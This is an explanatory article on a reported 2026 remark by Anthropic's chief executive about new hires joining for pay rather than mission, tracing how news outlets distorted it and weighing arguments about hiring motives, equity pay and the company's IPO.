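# Dario Amodei's reported concern that new Anthropic hires come for the pay

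## What was reported in August 2026, and how it was retold

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 3 August 2026, Axios published *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, a short article about how often leading AI researchers change employers. In its one sentence about Amodei, a "source familiar" said he was concerned about "new talent coming to the firm for the money rather than the mission". The sentence spread quickly, mostly as a joke, because Anthropic is among the best-paying employers in the field. Within a week, some outlets had reported it as an attack by Amodei on his own staff.

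Almost everything written about the remark since then rests on that one sentence, a paraphrase that quotes none of Amodei's own words. Punto Informatico's *Il CEO di Anthropic si stupisce che i dipendenti lavorino per soldi* attributes the article to Ina Fried and Madison Mills. They did not say when or where Amodei made the remark, or whether he made it once or often, in passing or as a warning. In news reports, a "source familiar" is someone who knows about a matter and whom the reporter has agreed not to name. The article does not say what this source was familiar with, so it is unclear whether the source heard Amodei speak or heard about the remark from someone else.

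The sentence is about people who are arriving, but "new talent" is a loose term at a company growing this fast. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), which cites the company's prospectus. At least four in five employees that September had therefore joined in the previous 21 months. Amodei may have meant a few star researchers recruited that summer, or most of the company.

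Fried and Mills put the sentence about Amodei's worry in a passage on money, directly after noting that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public. They begin the next passage by cautioning that pay alone does not explain why researchers move. The original article is mainly about the difficulty of keeping people, and Amodei's worry illustrates one motive among several.

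Amodei talks to his staff often, so a leak is easy to imagine, but its origin is hard to guess. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) describes him discussing his thoughts openly on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and trusting employees to keep them confidential. He also writes long memos there and addresses the whole staff twice a month, according to *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (Slashdot, 2026), which quotes The Washington Post. How to read his reported worry depends on where he voiced it. If he was addressing thousands of employees, it was partly a message to them. In a meeting about recruitment, the same words would describe a management problem, and over dinner they might reflect only a passing mood.

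### The company and its mission

Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). In a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei said that OpenAI had promised to build the technology in the right way, but that "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously", referring to making AI systems safe and predictable, and to the effects of their use by people, companies and states. Anthropic is now one of the frontier labs, the small group of companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models.

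Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company legally required to balance its shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. Its purpose, or mission, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic presents this mission to employees and applicants in strong terms. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, quoted its statement of values: "the mission is what we're all here for". A concern about why people join is therefore about whether they fit Anthropic's published description of its staff.

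In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO). The IPO took place in November and raised $81 billion at $83 a share, a price at which the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). Nobody had those figures when Axios published its sentence, but everyone in the industry expected very large sums.

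### How pay in shares works

Much of the argument over the remark concerns equity, which is pay in the form of company shares or rights to shares. An employer can give employees shares outright, or it can grant stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price the company fixes on the day of the grant. If the share price rises, the employee can buy at the fixed price and keep the difference. If it falls below the fixed price, the option is worth nothing, while a share given outright still has its market value.

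Employees' equity usually vests, meaning that they come to own it in stages as they stay at the company. After an IPO, employees and other insiders normally also cannot sell their shares during a lock-up period, which often lasts about six months.

Suppose a company grants a new engineer options on 4,000 shares at $20 each, and a quarter of them vest every year. After two years, 2,000 options have vested and the company goes public at $83, which was Anthropic's IPO price. (The other numbers are invented.) Each option is now worth $63, or $83 minus $20, so the vested half is worth $126,000. The unvested half is worth the same on paper, but an engineer who resigns that day loses it. The engineer can't turn any of the options into cash during the lock-up. If the share price has dropped to $50 when the lock-up ends, the vested options are worth $60,000 instead of $126,000.

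A colleague who joins a few weeks before the IPO might receive the same 4,000 options at $75. At $83 the grant is worth $32,000, against $252,000 for the engineer who joined two years earlier. This is why a coming IPO can attract people to a company and give them reason to hurry. Pay can therefore tempt newcomers with the prospect of a gain, while unvested equity gives existing employees a reason to stay whatever they think of the work.

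### The retellings

The first alterations came on the day of publication. Cristiano Ghidotti, writing in Punto Informatico, translated the Axios sentence into Italian accurately and set it apart as a quotation. But in the headline, Amodei is amazed ("si stupisce") that employees work for money. Axios had reported concern, and a person can be concerned about something he fully expects. The surprise added in the retelling makes the remark sound foolish. The headline also refers to employees in general instead of new recruits.

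The Next Web published *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* on 4 August. The text is fairly faithful to Axios. It traces the uproar to "a single line in an Axios report" and keeps the details that the source was unnamed and the concern was about new hires. It makes one small addition by saying that Amodei "has grown worried", which implies a change over time that Axios had not reported. The headline again relies on surprise, describing a chief executive who "just discovered people might take them for the money".

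The same day, the portal Sina published a Chinese version, *Anthropic CEO担忧曝光* (2026), credited to the technology site IT Home. Its headline translates roughly as "Anthropic CEO's worry exposed: employees work only for money, not for the AI mission". This adds the word "only" and again widens the worry from recruits to all staff.

The best-known distortion followed on 5 August, when the technology site Futurism published *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026). The article is much milder than its headline. It attributes to Axios, and to a source familiar with the matter, a concern that new hires are joining for the money. Landymore then complains that this is an odd worry for a company heading for a trillion-dollar IPO, whose founder had left OpenAI partly because it was becoming too commercial. Nothing in the Axios article corresponds to "untrustworthy"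 or to "rats". The headline is sarcastic, and most people who opened the article will have seen that, but many more people see a headline in a feed than read the article.

ifeng's *Anthropic CEO急了* (9 August 2026), a Chinese article produced by the AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan, quotes Amodei as warning inside the company that more and more people are (in translation) in it for the money and not for the mission. It gives no source for the quotation. The wording closely follows the Axios paraphrase, but the article turns it into direct speech and adds a trend ("more and more") and a setting (an internal warning) that Axios did not supply. The headline goes further and says the newcomers are all coming for money. Readers are less likely to discount an invented quotation like this than an obvious insult, and later writers may copy it as evidence.

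An undated article in the British weekly Eastern Eye, *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*, retold the story more sympathetically and added two details. It described the Axios source as a person "familiar with internal discussions" and attributed Amodei's worry to the company's rapid growth and soaring valuation. Both details are plausible, but neither is in the Axios article of 3 August. Eastern Eye also counted the remark among a series in which Amodei had "publicly challenged" the industry's hiring culture. He had spoken publicly about pay and culture before, but as far as anyone has reported, he made this remark in private.

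Axios itself returned to the subject on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic's culture interview, the part of hiring that deals with values, includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the share price. As background, Mills wrote that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for "the right reasons". The claim is again attributed to "a source familiar", and the words "the right reasons" link to the 3 August article. The source may well be the same person, so the second report cannot count as independent confirmation of the first.

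The new wording, "the right reasons", is also more of a moral judgement than "for the money", which only describes a motive. The web page's short description, which search engines and social networks often display, is blunter and omits both the source and the word "newer": Amodei "is worried employees are coming to the AI lab for the wrong reasons". Mills may have been closer to Amodei's vocabulary here than in the first article. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% on culture, not AI training* has him explaining that he tries to make sure staff have faith that their colleagues are there "for the right reason". That remark expresses an aim for the company without accusing anyone.

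A day later, in Fortune, Fore changed the substance of the claim, writing that Amodei had reportedly expressed concerns about how the company's enormous financial incentives could affect its ability to retain employees "genuinely committed to its mission". The link again leads to the Axios article of 3 August, which contains no such statement about Anthropic. Both versions concern money and commitment, but the risk in the Axios version is hiring the wrong people, while in the Fortune version it is losing the right ones, perhaps because they have become rich enough to stop working. A company could have either problem without the other. Careful selection might help with the first, but it would do little to stop a committed engineer from retiring early.

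By 1 December the worry was being retold as a public position. In the later Fortune article, Fore wrote that Amodei "has tried to make clear" that a financial windfall should not be the main reason for joining Anthropic, then turned to the Axios report of 24 August about the interview question. That report is better sourced than the remark, since Mills drew on several people, including an applicant and former employees. But interviewers ask candidates that question in private, so it shows how the company hires and is not a public statement by Amodei.

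### The claim about departing employees

The original report does not support versions of the story in which Amodei disparages people who leave Anthropic. Its sentence about Amodei is about people joining, and the only researcher it names as moving to or from Anthropic, the Nobel laureate John Jumper, was joining from Google. The departures Fried and Mills described were from other companies, including Thinking Machines Lab, Google and Meta.

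That context may be where the confusion began. The sentence about new hires appeared in an article about departures, under a title about loyalty, so a hurried reader could easily think the complaint was about people leaving. The word "rats" in the Futurism headline would have encouraged that misreading, since rats proverbially leave sinking ships. This explanation is a guess, though, and no retelling documents it.

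Amodei has made similar remarks that could have been mixed into the story, though none of them disparages people who leave. In the ifeng article, he declines to raise salaries to prevent poaching and says he would let people go if OpenAI or Google DeepMind offered more, because matching such bids would be unfair to colleagues and would damage the culture. The passage credits that culture with a company valuation of $300 billion, less than a third of the $965 billion that Landymore gave for Anthropic that same week, so it is probably older material. It resembles what Amodei said in the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers packages of $100 million and he criticized paying one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Fortune (2025) described him as proud of the employees who had turned Meta down, and gave Anthropic's retention rate for people hired over the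 previous two years as 80 per cent, against 78 per cent at Google DeepMind.

In March 2026, Amodei apologised for a leaked internal memo in which he had called staff at OpenAI, a competitor, "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The memo shows that he can be harsh in internal messages and that such messages can leak, but it is not evidence about the August remark, for which no memo has surfaced.

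The closest thing to a comment from Amodei on people leaving Anthropic came in November, too late to have prompted the August stories. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026), he said that two people who had left the company came back within two weeks and apologised. He told the story to show how attractive the company is and explain why people stay, though it can sound somewhat self-satisfied.

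### Whether Amodei or Anthropic confirmed it

Neither Anthropic nor Amodei has publicly confirmed, denied or explained the remark. Eastern Eye noted that Anthropic had not commented on the reported discussions, and Mills's article of 24 August, the natural place for a reply, contains none on this point. On 15 August Amodei made what Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) called rare social media remarks, but he was answering a different criticism, that his warnings about lost jobs and concentrated power had fed public hostility to AI.

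Amodei came closest to the subject in November, shortly before the IPO, in a live-streamed conversation with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan. Gazete Oksijen, drawing on Business Insider, reported that Amodei spends 40 to 50 per cent of his working time on talent and culture, and that Anthropic turns away technically brilliant candidates who do not fit. He said he prefers people with small egos who work well in a team and care about the public good. These remarks are on the record, and they make the August report easier to believe, since a chief executive who spends that much time on whom to hire has presumably thought about why they apply. But they describe policy, he made them when he was about to sell shares to the public, and they do not establish that he was dissatisfied with the new recruits.

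On 30 November Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that "many joined because we were known for some responsible or positive practice X". Fore quoted the passage the next day. This public account is compatible with the private worry, because "many" does not exclude others who came for different reasons, and because Amodei was arguing that good conduct helps to win talent.

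The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that the account is true. Companies often let anonymous accounts of private remarks pass, and to contest this one Anthropic would have had to argue that its chief executive did not mind why people joined. Amodei probably did voice a worry of this kind at least once, because Axios stood by the account three weeks later and it fits what he has said on the record. It is not known how strongly he put it or which recruits he had in mind.

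## The view that a hire's motive matters to a safety company

The August remark came without reasons, but Amodei has talked for years about who should work at Anthropic and why. His statements supply much of an argument for caring about a recruit's motive:

1. A company that puts safety first will sometimes have to give up revenue for it.
2. Its employees must then carry out that decision, or at least accept it.
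3. People who joined for the value of the shares have a reason to resist it.
4. The mix of motives among the staff therefore matters, and it matters more as the company grows.

Amodei has said on the record that safety can cost revenue and that a growing company must be careful about whom it hires. The step connecting these points, about whether employees accept or resist a decision that costs revenue, is an inference.

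### Giving up revenue for safety

Amodei's usual example of Anthropic putting its mission ahead of revenue is the first version of Claude. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, he said that Anthropic held the model back for roughly six months, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the company was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences" but "set the culture of the company". In February 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote more generally that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He added that the company would stop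 if it ever concluded that safe AI was impossible.

Outsiders have questioned how much Anthropic has sacrificed. Mills pointed out that two of its best-known sacrifices may not have reduced its revenue. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, but the Claude app then topped the US app store charts. Anthropic also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber operations, and it is equally unclear how much revenue it lost by doing so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the IPO prospectus, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow its development of AI unless the rest of the industry did too.

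In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain capability level unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*. The company cited competitive pressure and a lack of regulation, neither of which is related to who had recently joined. Leaders can loosen safety rules for commercial reasons even if the whole staff is devoted to the mission, so careful hiring can deal with only part of the pressure.

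### What employees could do about a costly decision

Suppose Anthropic found a worrying test result in a finished model and decided to delay its release for six months. Its leaders could announce the delay on their own, but they would need researchers to keep looking for problems that might prolong it, and engineers and sales staff to stay while rivals took Anthropic's customers. An employee who cared mainly about the shares could argue that the test was too strict, describe an ambiguous result as harmless, or leave. Employees also have some formal power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing them and the founders together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies.

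The sums are large enough to influence people. The average employee's stake is worth more than $40 million, so a delay that took a quarter off the IPO price would cost them more than $10 million. Someone who joined for the mission would lose just as much as someone who came only for the shares, but would also get something they wanted from the decision. Anthropic asks applicants about an extreme version of this choice. One told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero.

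Anthropic's published values also give ordinary employees a part in such decisions. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and says that "none of us are bystanders". The company therefore has more reason to ask why people joined than it would if it wanted them only to follow instructions.

### The mix of people in a growing company

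Amodei made his clearest statement about mixing committed employees with others in November 2024, when he compared two imaginary companies in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. One has 100 people, all very able, motivated and "aligned with the mission". The other has 1,000 people, of whom 200 fit that description and 800 are random employees of big technology companies. Amodei prefers the smaller company, even though it has half as many committed people, because everyone there sees dedicated colleagues all around and trusts them. In the larger company, people do not fully trust each other, so managers need "a lot of processes and a lot of guardrails" and have to settle political battles, all of which slows the work.

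This was a practical problem for him at the time. Anthropic had grown from 300 to about 800 people in the first seven or eight months of 2024. He had then slowed hiring, adding only 100 to 150 people over the next three months, because he saw a turning point at around a thousand. The company had 2,500 employees by February 2026 and more than 5,000 by the end of September. By November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was listing "IPO hopefuls" among the parties to a dispute over what kind of company Anthropic should be.

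The thought experiment only partly supports the argument about safety. The 800 random employees are presumably less able as well as less committed, so the comparison does not show the effect of motive alone. Amodei also complains that distrust makes a company slow, but he does not predict that the 800 would oppose a safety decision. Distrust could still make such decisions harder, since teams that suspect each other's motives may see a proposed delay as an attempt to hold them back.

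### Meta's offers and the refusal to match them

In the summer of 2025, Meta made offers reported at $100 million to hire competitors' staff for a new "superintelligence" laboratory. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that at least seven OpenAI employees moved to Meta. Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* says a former Apple researcher was reportedly offered more than $200 million. Meta also approached Anthropic's staff and hired at least one of them, the software engineer Joel Pobar.

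Amodei responded with a company-wide Slack post. He told employees that Anthropic would not compromise its principles on pay and fairness "to respond individually to these offers", according to his account in the Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). He said plenty of people had turned Meta down, and some would not even talk to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

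The refusal followed from the way Anthropic sets pay. The company assigns every candidate to a level, each with its own compensation, and does not negotiate over the level. That was still the practice in August 2026, when Mills summed it up as "What you're offered is what you get."

Amodei defends the system on the grounds that bargaining is unfair. He likened an offer from Meta to a dart that Zuckerberg throws at a board of names. Suppose two engineers at the same level do equally good work, and Meta happens to call one of them. If Anthropic matched the offer, the gap in their pay would reflect Meta's choice rather than their work. Other employees might also conclude that the way to get a raise is through a competitor's offer. Amodei did not state that last consequence, but he warned that such offers can really hurt a company only if it panics and destroys its own culture by treating people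 unfairly.

Even with fixed pay levels, the value of an employee's equity can still depend on when they joined, and joining at a lucky time is hardly a better reason for wealth than being picked at random. A ban on negotiating doesn't keep pay low either. In August 2026, Fore found Anthropic advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one grade of software engineer.

Amodei said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", by which he meant alignment with the mission. He also spoke of selection effects, which are changes in who accepts an offer. A company that recruits with enormous sums may end up with the people who care most about money. He was confident that Anthropic's employees were there "because they truly believe in the mission", and he called the refusal to match Meta's offers a unifying moment.

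The retention figures fit his account. Burleigh reported a two-year retention rate of 80 per cent at Anthropic, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. But much of that period came before Meta's offers, and Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that Anthropic was already drawing engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the start of June. Chief executives also tend to say such things about their staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers either.

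Staying at Anthropic was also an excellent investment. Burleigh put the company's value at $61.5 billion in August 2025, and Fore put it at $1.35 trillion after the IPO, about 22 times as much. Existing shareholders gained less than that because the company issued new shares. Still, an engineer who cared only about money and foresaw this growth could have turned Meta down too.

A year later, Amodei's point about selection effects applied to his own company. In 2025 Meta was offering the most money, and those who stayed at Anthropic had at least refused a large and certain sum. By August 2026 Anthropic's shares were among the most attractive rewards in the industry, so accepting a job there was much weaker evidence of a person's motives.

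### Culture as the chief executive's work

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture was good. The company had become too large for him to be involved in every model and product, and he thought he could achieve more by keeping people working together. He wanted them to feel the mission and to trust one another's reasons for being there. He thought Anthropic had done this extraordinarily well, though not perfectly.

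His main method is a talk he gives to the whole staff every two weeks. He brings a three- or four-page document and speaks for an hour on a few topics, which may include the models in development, competitors or geopolitics. Then he takes questions. Much of the staff attends, in person or online. The talk is known as the "Dario Vision Quest". He resisted the name because it made him sound as if he were going off to smoke peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus. Between talks he writes in his own Slack channel, often about concerns that employees have raised in internal surveys. He tries to acknowledge problems and avoid "corpo speak", and he said that a leader can be "entirely unfiltered" in a company of people he trusts.

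This way of running a company gives Amodei further reasons to care why people join. He can speak freely to thousands of employees only if almost none of them will use what they hear for their own benefit. The trust he described is also trust between employees, so a newcomer who talks constantly about the value of their options can weaken it among dozens of colleagues, even if the newcomer's work is excellent. The reported August remark could also weaken that trust, since employees who read that their chief executive doubts the newcomers have a new reason to doubt them too.

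### Telling rivals why they were turned down

Amodei hopes that Anthropic will improve other companies' behaviour as well as its own. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that helps it attract staff and customers, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. Amodei wrote in the November essay that he asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to name it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

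He had described a more pointed version at a 2024 conference, in remarks Fore quoted. He said he tells recruits to write a document for the competitor listing their reasons for choosing Anthropic. After five of these, he said, the competitor "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

The method relies on frontier labs competing for the same small group of researchers. A lab that loses a candidate may not know why, but it can learn what to change from a letter that names a safety practice. The letter also gives people inside the lab who already wanted the practice an argument to put to their managers. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its published rules for handling the risks of more capable models, had helped in a similar way. Employees elsewhere who were trying to introduce such rules could tell their leaders that Anthropic had already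 done it.

All this works only if recruits really chose Anthropic for such reasons. Suppose five recruits write to a rival, praising Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. If they are sincere, the rival can attract similar candidates by funding the same research. But if they came for the shares and mentioned interpretability to please their new employer, the rival would spend the money, keep losing candidates and learn to ignore such letters. Recruits who admitted they had come for the shares would only encourage the rival to pay more.

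Amodei says a handful of letters can be enough, so the method could still work if a fair number of recruits came for the money. But the evidence that it works is his own testimony, and he described it in the essay without naming a company or a practice. Rivals also have some reason to discount a letter that a recruit writes at a new employer's request.

Amodei acknowledged that the race to the top works better if Anthropic is the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Leading also makes Anthropic's shares more valuable, so his strategy helps attract the recruits he is reported to worry about, who care about little besides the pay.

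### Careful work done for pay

One objection is that many people do safety-critical work for a salary. Airline passengers rely on mechanics' training, checklists and inspections, whatever the mechanics' motives, and Anthropic could likewise check its employees' work rather than their motives. Mills quoted a post on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, by an applicant who admitted that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and said they wanted to remain ethical "while building a sustaining business". The interviewer did not seem to like the answer, but the applicant might have made an excellent safety engineer.

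Amodei himself has proposed checks that do not depend on anyone's motives. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. They do so partly because nobody expects bankers to be motivated by the public good.

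The objection is probably right for most of the work at a frontier lab. When a manager can specify a task and check the result, a conscientious professional who came for the pay should do as well as a believer in the mission, and better than a careless one. Checks are less reliable when only one person knows that something may be wrong. A researcher who notices an odd result the evening before a release could let it pass without recording it, and an evaluator might never learn of it. Professional pride will often make the researcher speak up. But a report that delays the release could cost the researcher millions of dollars, and few airline mechanics have that much reason to stay silent.

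Checks also take time, and in 2024 Amodei treated the extra processes of a low-trust company as a serious handicap. That complaint is somewhat weaker now that he wants the whole industry to slow down.

Commitment probably matters most when a company's leaders are giving way to commercial pressure. A professional who works only for pay would presumably obey an order to release a model too early as readily as an order to halt a release. Someone has to be willing to object. Some employees do take public positions on such matters, as 1,171 people at frontier AI companies did when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow automated AI development. The Axios sentence contrasts money with the mission, but a recruit can want both. The argument requires only that they care enough about the mission to accept a loss for it.

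## The view that a company paying top salaries has no ground for complaint

Most people who commented on the August remark found it absurd that Anthropic, of all companies, should worry about recruits who want money. Some said that working for money is normal. Others said that Anthropic had created the incentive by paying so much, and the harshest critics said that the company and its leaders are drawn by money too. Many of the critics accused Amodei of hypocrisy, which would require him or his company to break a standard they apply to others. Much of what the critics pointed out is ironic but not inconsistent.

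### Working for money is normal

Most of the jokes made this point. The Next Web recorded two that spread within hours, "Breaking: people work for money" and "Local man discovers economy", without saying who wrote them. The serious argument behind them is that a job is an exchange, and an employer that gets good work has received what it paid for.

Landymore added that newcomers can hardly be blamed for wanting money now if Amodei is right in predicting that AI will wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs within a few years. Some applicants treat the job as an investment. Fore reported that they spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for the interviews, and the founder of one coaching company said the "calculus makes sense" if the coaching raises a salary by $200,000.

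The Axios sentence described people who come for the money "rather than the mission", so the worry was about their lack of interest in the mission, not their wish to be paid. An employer can pay well without welcoming every motive. A country may pay its judges generously so that good lawyers will take the post, and still be uneasy about a candidate who is interested only in the salary. The jokes work best against the headlines' portrayal of Amodei as astonished, but Axios reported no astonishment, so they point to an irony at most.

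### What Anthropic pays

The engineer Gergely Orosz was more critical. He said it was strange for Anthropic to worry that people come for the pay when it reportedly pays more than any other AI lab.

Published figures on Anthropic's pay measure different things. American employers that sponsor foreign workers for H-1B visas must report those workers' base salaries, which exclude bonuses and equity, to the Department of Labor. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* lists the 2025 filings by job title, and Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires, with base salaries hitting $1.38M* (2026) relays Business Insider's reporting on later filings. Levels.fyi's *Anthropic Salaries* collects current and former employees' reports of their total pay, including equity. Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026) uses the November prospectus to calculate the company's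 average cost per employee.

| Measure | Period | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base salary, technical staff, median | 2025 | $315,000 | Ellis |
| Base salary, research engineers, median | 2025 | $215,000 | Ellis |
| Base salary, recruiters, median | 2025 | $113,000 | Ellis |
| Base salaries of two technical employees | First half of fiscal 2026 | $1.12 million and $1.38 million | Shopifreaks |
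| Total yearly pay, lowest- to highest-paid role | March 2026 | $198,588 to $759,413 | Levels.fyi |
| Advertised base salary, staff software engineer | November 2026 | $350,000 to $850,000 | Fore |
| Company's cost per employee per month | July to September 2026 | $106,920 | Kabir |

Cash salaries are very high for technical staff and more ordinary elsewhere. Most of the attention goes to extreme cases, such as the two salaries above $1 million. Those belong to people with the catch-all title "Member of Technical Staff", who could be top researchers or senior executives. In November Anthropic was advertising about 120 jobs in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, so many of its new hires will never earn a researcher's salary.

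Hale (2026) described the monthly cost per employee as wages in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, but it is an accounting cost. Kabir's average is the $1.7 billion in employee compensation expenses that Anthropic reported for the quarter, divided by three months and by the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. Such expenses normally cover equity and benefits as well as salary.

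The cost a company records for equity can also differ from what the employee receives. Companies usually record shares at their value on the day of the grant and spread that cost over the vesting period. Suppose an employer grants an engineer 4,000 shares worth $20 each, vesting over four years, and records a cost of $20,000 a year. If the price has risen to $83 when the first 1,000 shares vest, the engineer receives shares worth $83,000, but the recorded cost is still $20,000.

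Anthropic's quarterly results allow a rough split of pay between cash and equity. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Without stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable gifts, the company had an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, or a profit of about $2.6 billion. Those two items therefore came to about $3.1 billion, of which gift matching was $2 billion and stock-based pay roughly $1.1 billion. If the $1.7 billion compensation expense includes all the stock-based pay, about two-thirds of it was equity, and the rest averaged less than $40,000 per employee a month. That is still around $450,000 a year, but well under half the average if the whole expense is treated as wages.

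### Whether Anthropic pays more than OpenAI

Landymore wrote that Anthropic pays some of the best salaries in the business, and the figures support this. Whether Orosz's stronger claim is true depends on what counts as pay. It was true of the highest base salaries in the 2025 visa filings. *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025) gave a maximum of $690,000 at Anthropic and $530,000 at OpenAI. But a maximum can reflect a single person, and Anthropic's was for a research engineer, a job with a median salary less than a third of that.

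Total pay figures from spring 2026, however, suggest that OpenAI paid more than Anthropic. A blog post by Valenx Press, a weaker source, cites a Levels.fyi median of $860,000 a year for OpenAI product managers in April, including $550,000 in stock. In March, the best-paid role that Levels.fyi listed at Anthropic earned about $100,000 less. This is a loose comparison because the jobs are different. Valenx Press also found that advertised base salaries for similar safety roles topped out at $385,000 at both companies.

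Figures that include equity also go out of date quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion by August, so shares granted at the start of the year had gained a great deal by the time Orosz commented. Anthropic may well have been the better payer by then, counting what recent grants had become worth. But a recruit who joined in August got shares at the August price. At the very top, neither company matched Meta, which had recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. (The researcher left after a year, according to Kabir.)

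The claim that Anthropic pays more than any other lab is therefore unproven.

### Whether Anthropic created the problem

Orosz's argument doesn't depend on the ranking, because Anthropic clearly pays enough to attract people who care about little besides pay. A company that advertises a salary of up to $850,000 and adds shares can hardly blame applicants for wanting the money. Anthropic also decides what to offer, so if Amodei dislikes the result, the obvious remedy is to pay less.

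Anthropic's best reply is that its competitors set the pay for talent. In its prospectus, which Fore quoted, the company called the competition to hire and keep qualified people "exceptionally intense" and said it had "escalated significantly". If Anthropic offered engineers $200,000 a year and rivals offered $600,000, some would still choose Anthropic, but probably not enough to staff a frontier lab, and the others would join companies that Anthropic considers less careful.

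That reply still leaves Anthropic with options. The company refused to match Meta's offers in 2025, so it was willing to lose some people over pay. It can also change the form of pay, and to some extent it has. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that when employees pledge shares to charity, Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. The newer staff get the smaller match, although theirs are the motives that reportedly worry Amodei. About half the staff take part. The match makes the same grant worth more to an employee who wants to give money away than to one who wants to keep it. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded $2 billion for the match, more than its whole compensation expense.

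The scheme also blurs the contrast in the Axios sentence, since a recruit could come for the money and intend to give most of it away.

A person can consistently regret a side effect of a policy they would choose again. A city can build a stadium to attract visitors and still dislike the traffic. Amodei would be inconsistent if he offered the money and then condemned people for accepting it, but he condemns people only in the retellings. Orosz identified an irony and also made the fair practical point that if pay is attracting the wrong people, the company that designs the pay is responsible.

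### The IPO and the founders' wealth

Landymore went further, arguing that Anthropic itself had turned to money and that its coming IPO would leave its moral duty at the mercy of Wall Street forever. On the day trading began, Tangermann (2026) likewise wrote in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the company would answer to its shareholders "first and foremost".

This overstates the power of outside shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic does not answer to them alone. According to its amended prospectus, *S-1/A-2*, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board. Tangermann quoted the law professor Ann Lipton, who told The Verge that people either trust the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to weigh society's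 interests properly or they don't. Much therefore depends on what the founders want.

Each of Anthropic's founders holds about 240 million shares, which were worth roughly $14 billion before the IPO (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the IPO price, Amodei's stake was worth about $19.9 billion (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*). It is awkward for someone with that much money in the company to question a recruit's interest in a tiny fraction of it.

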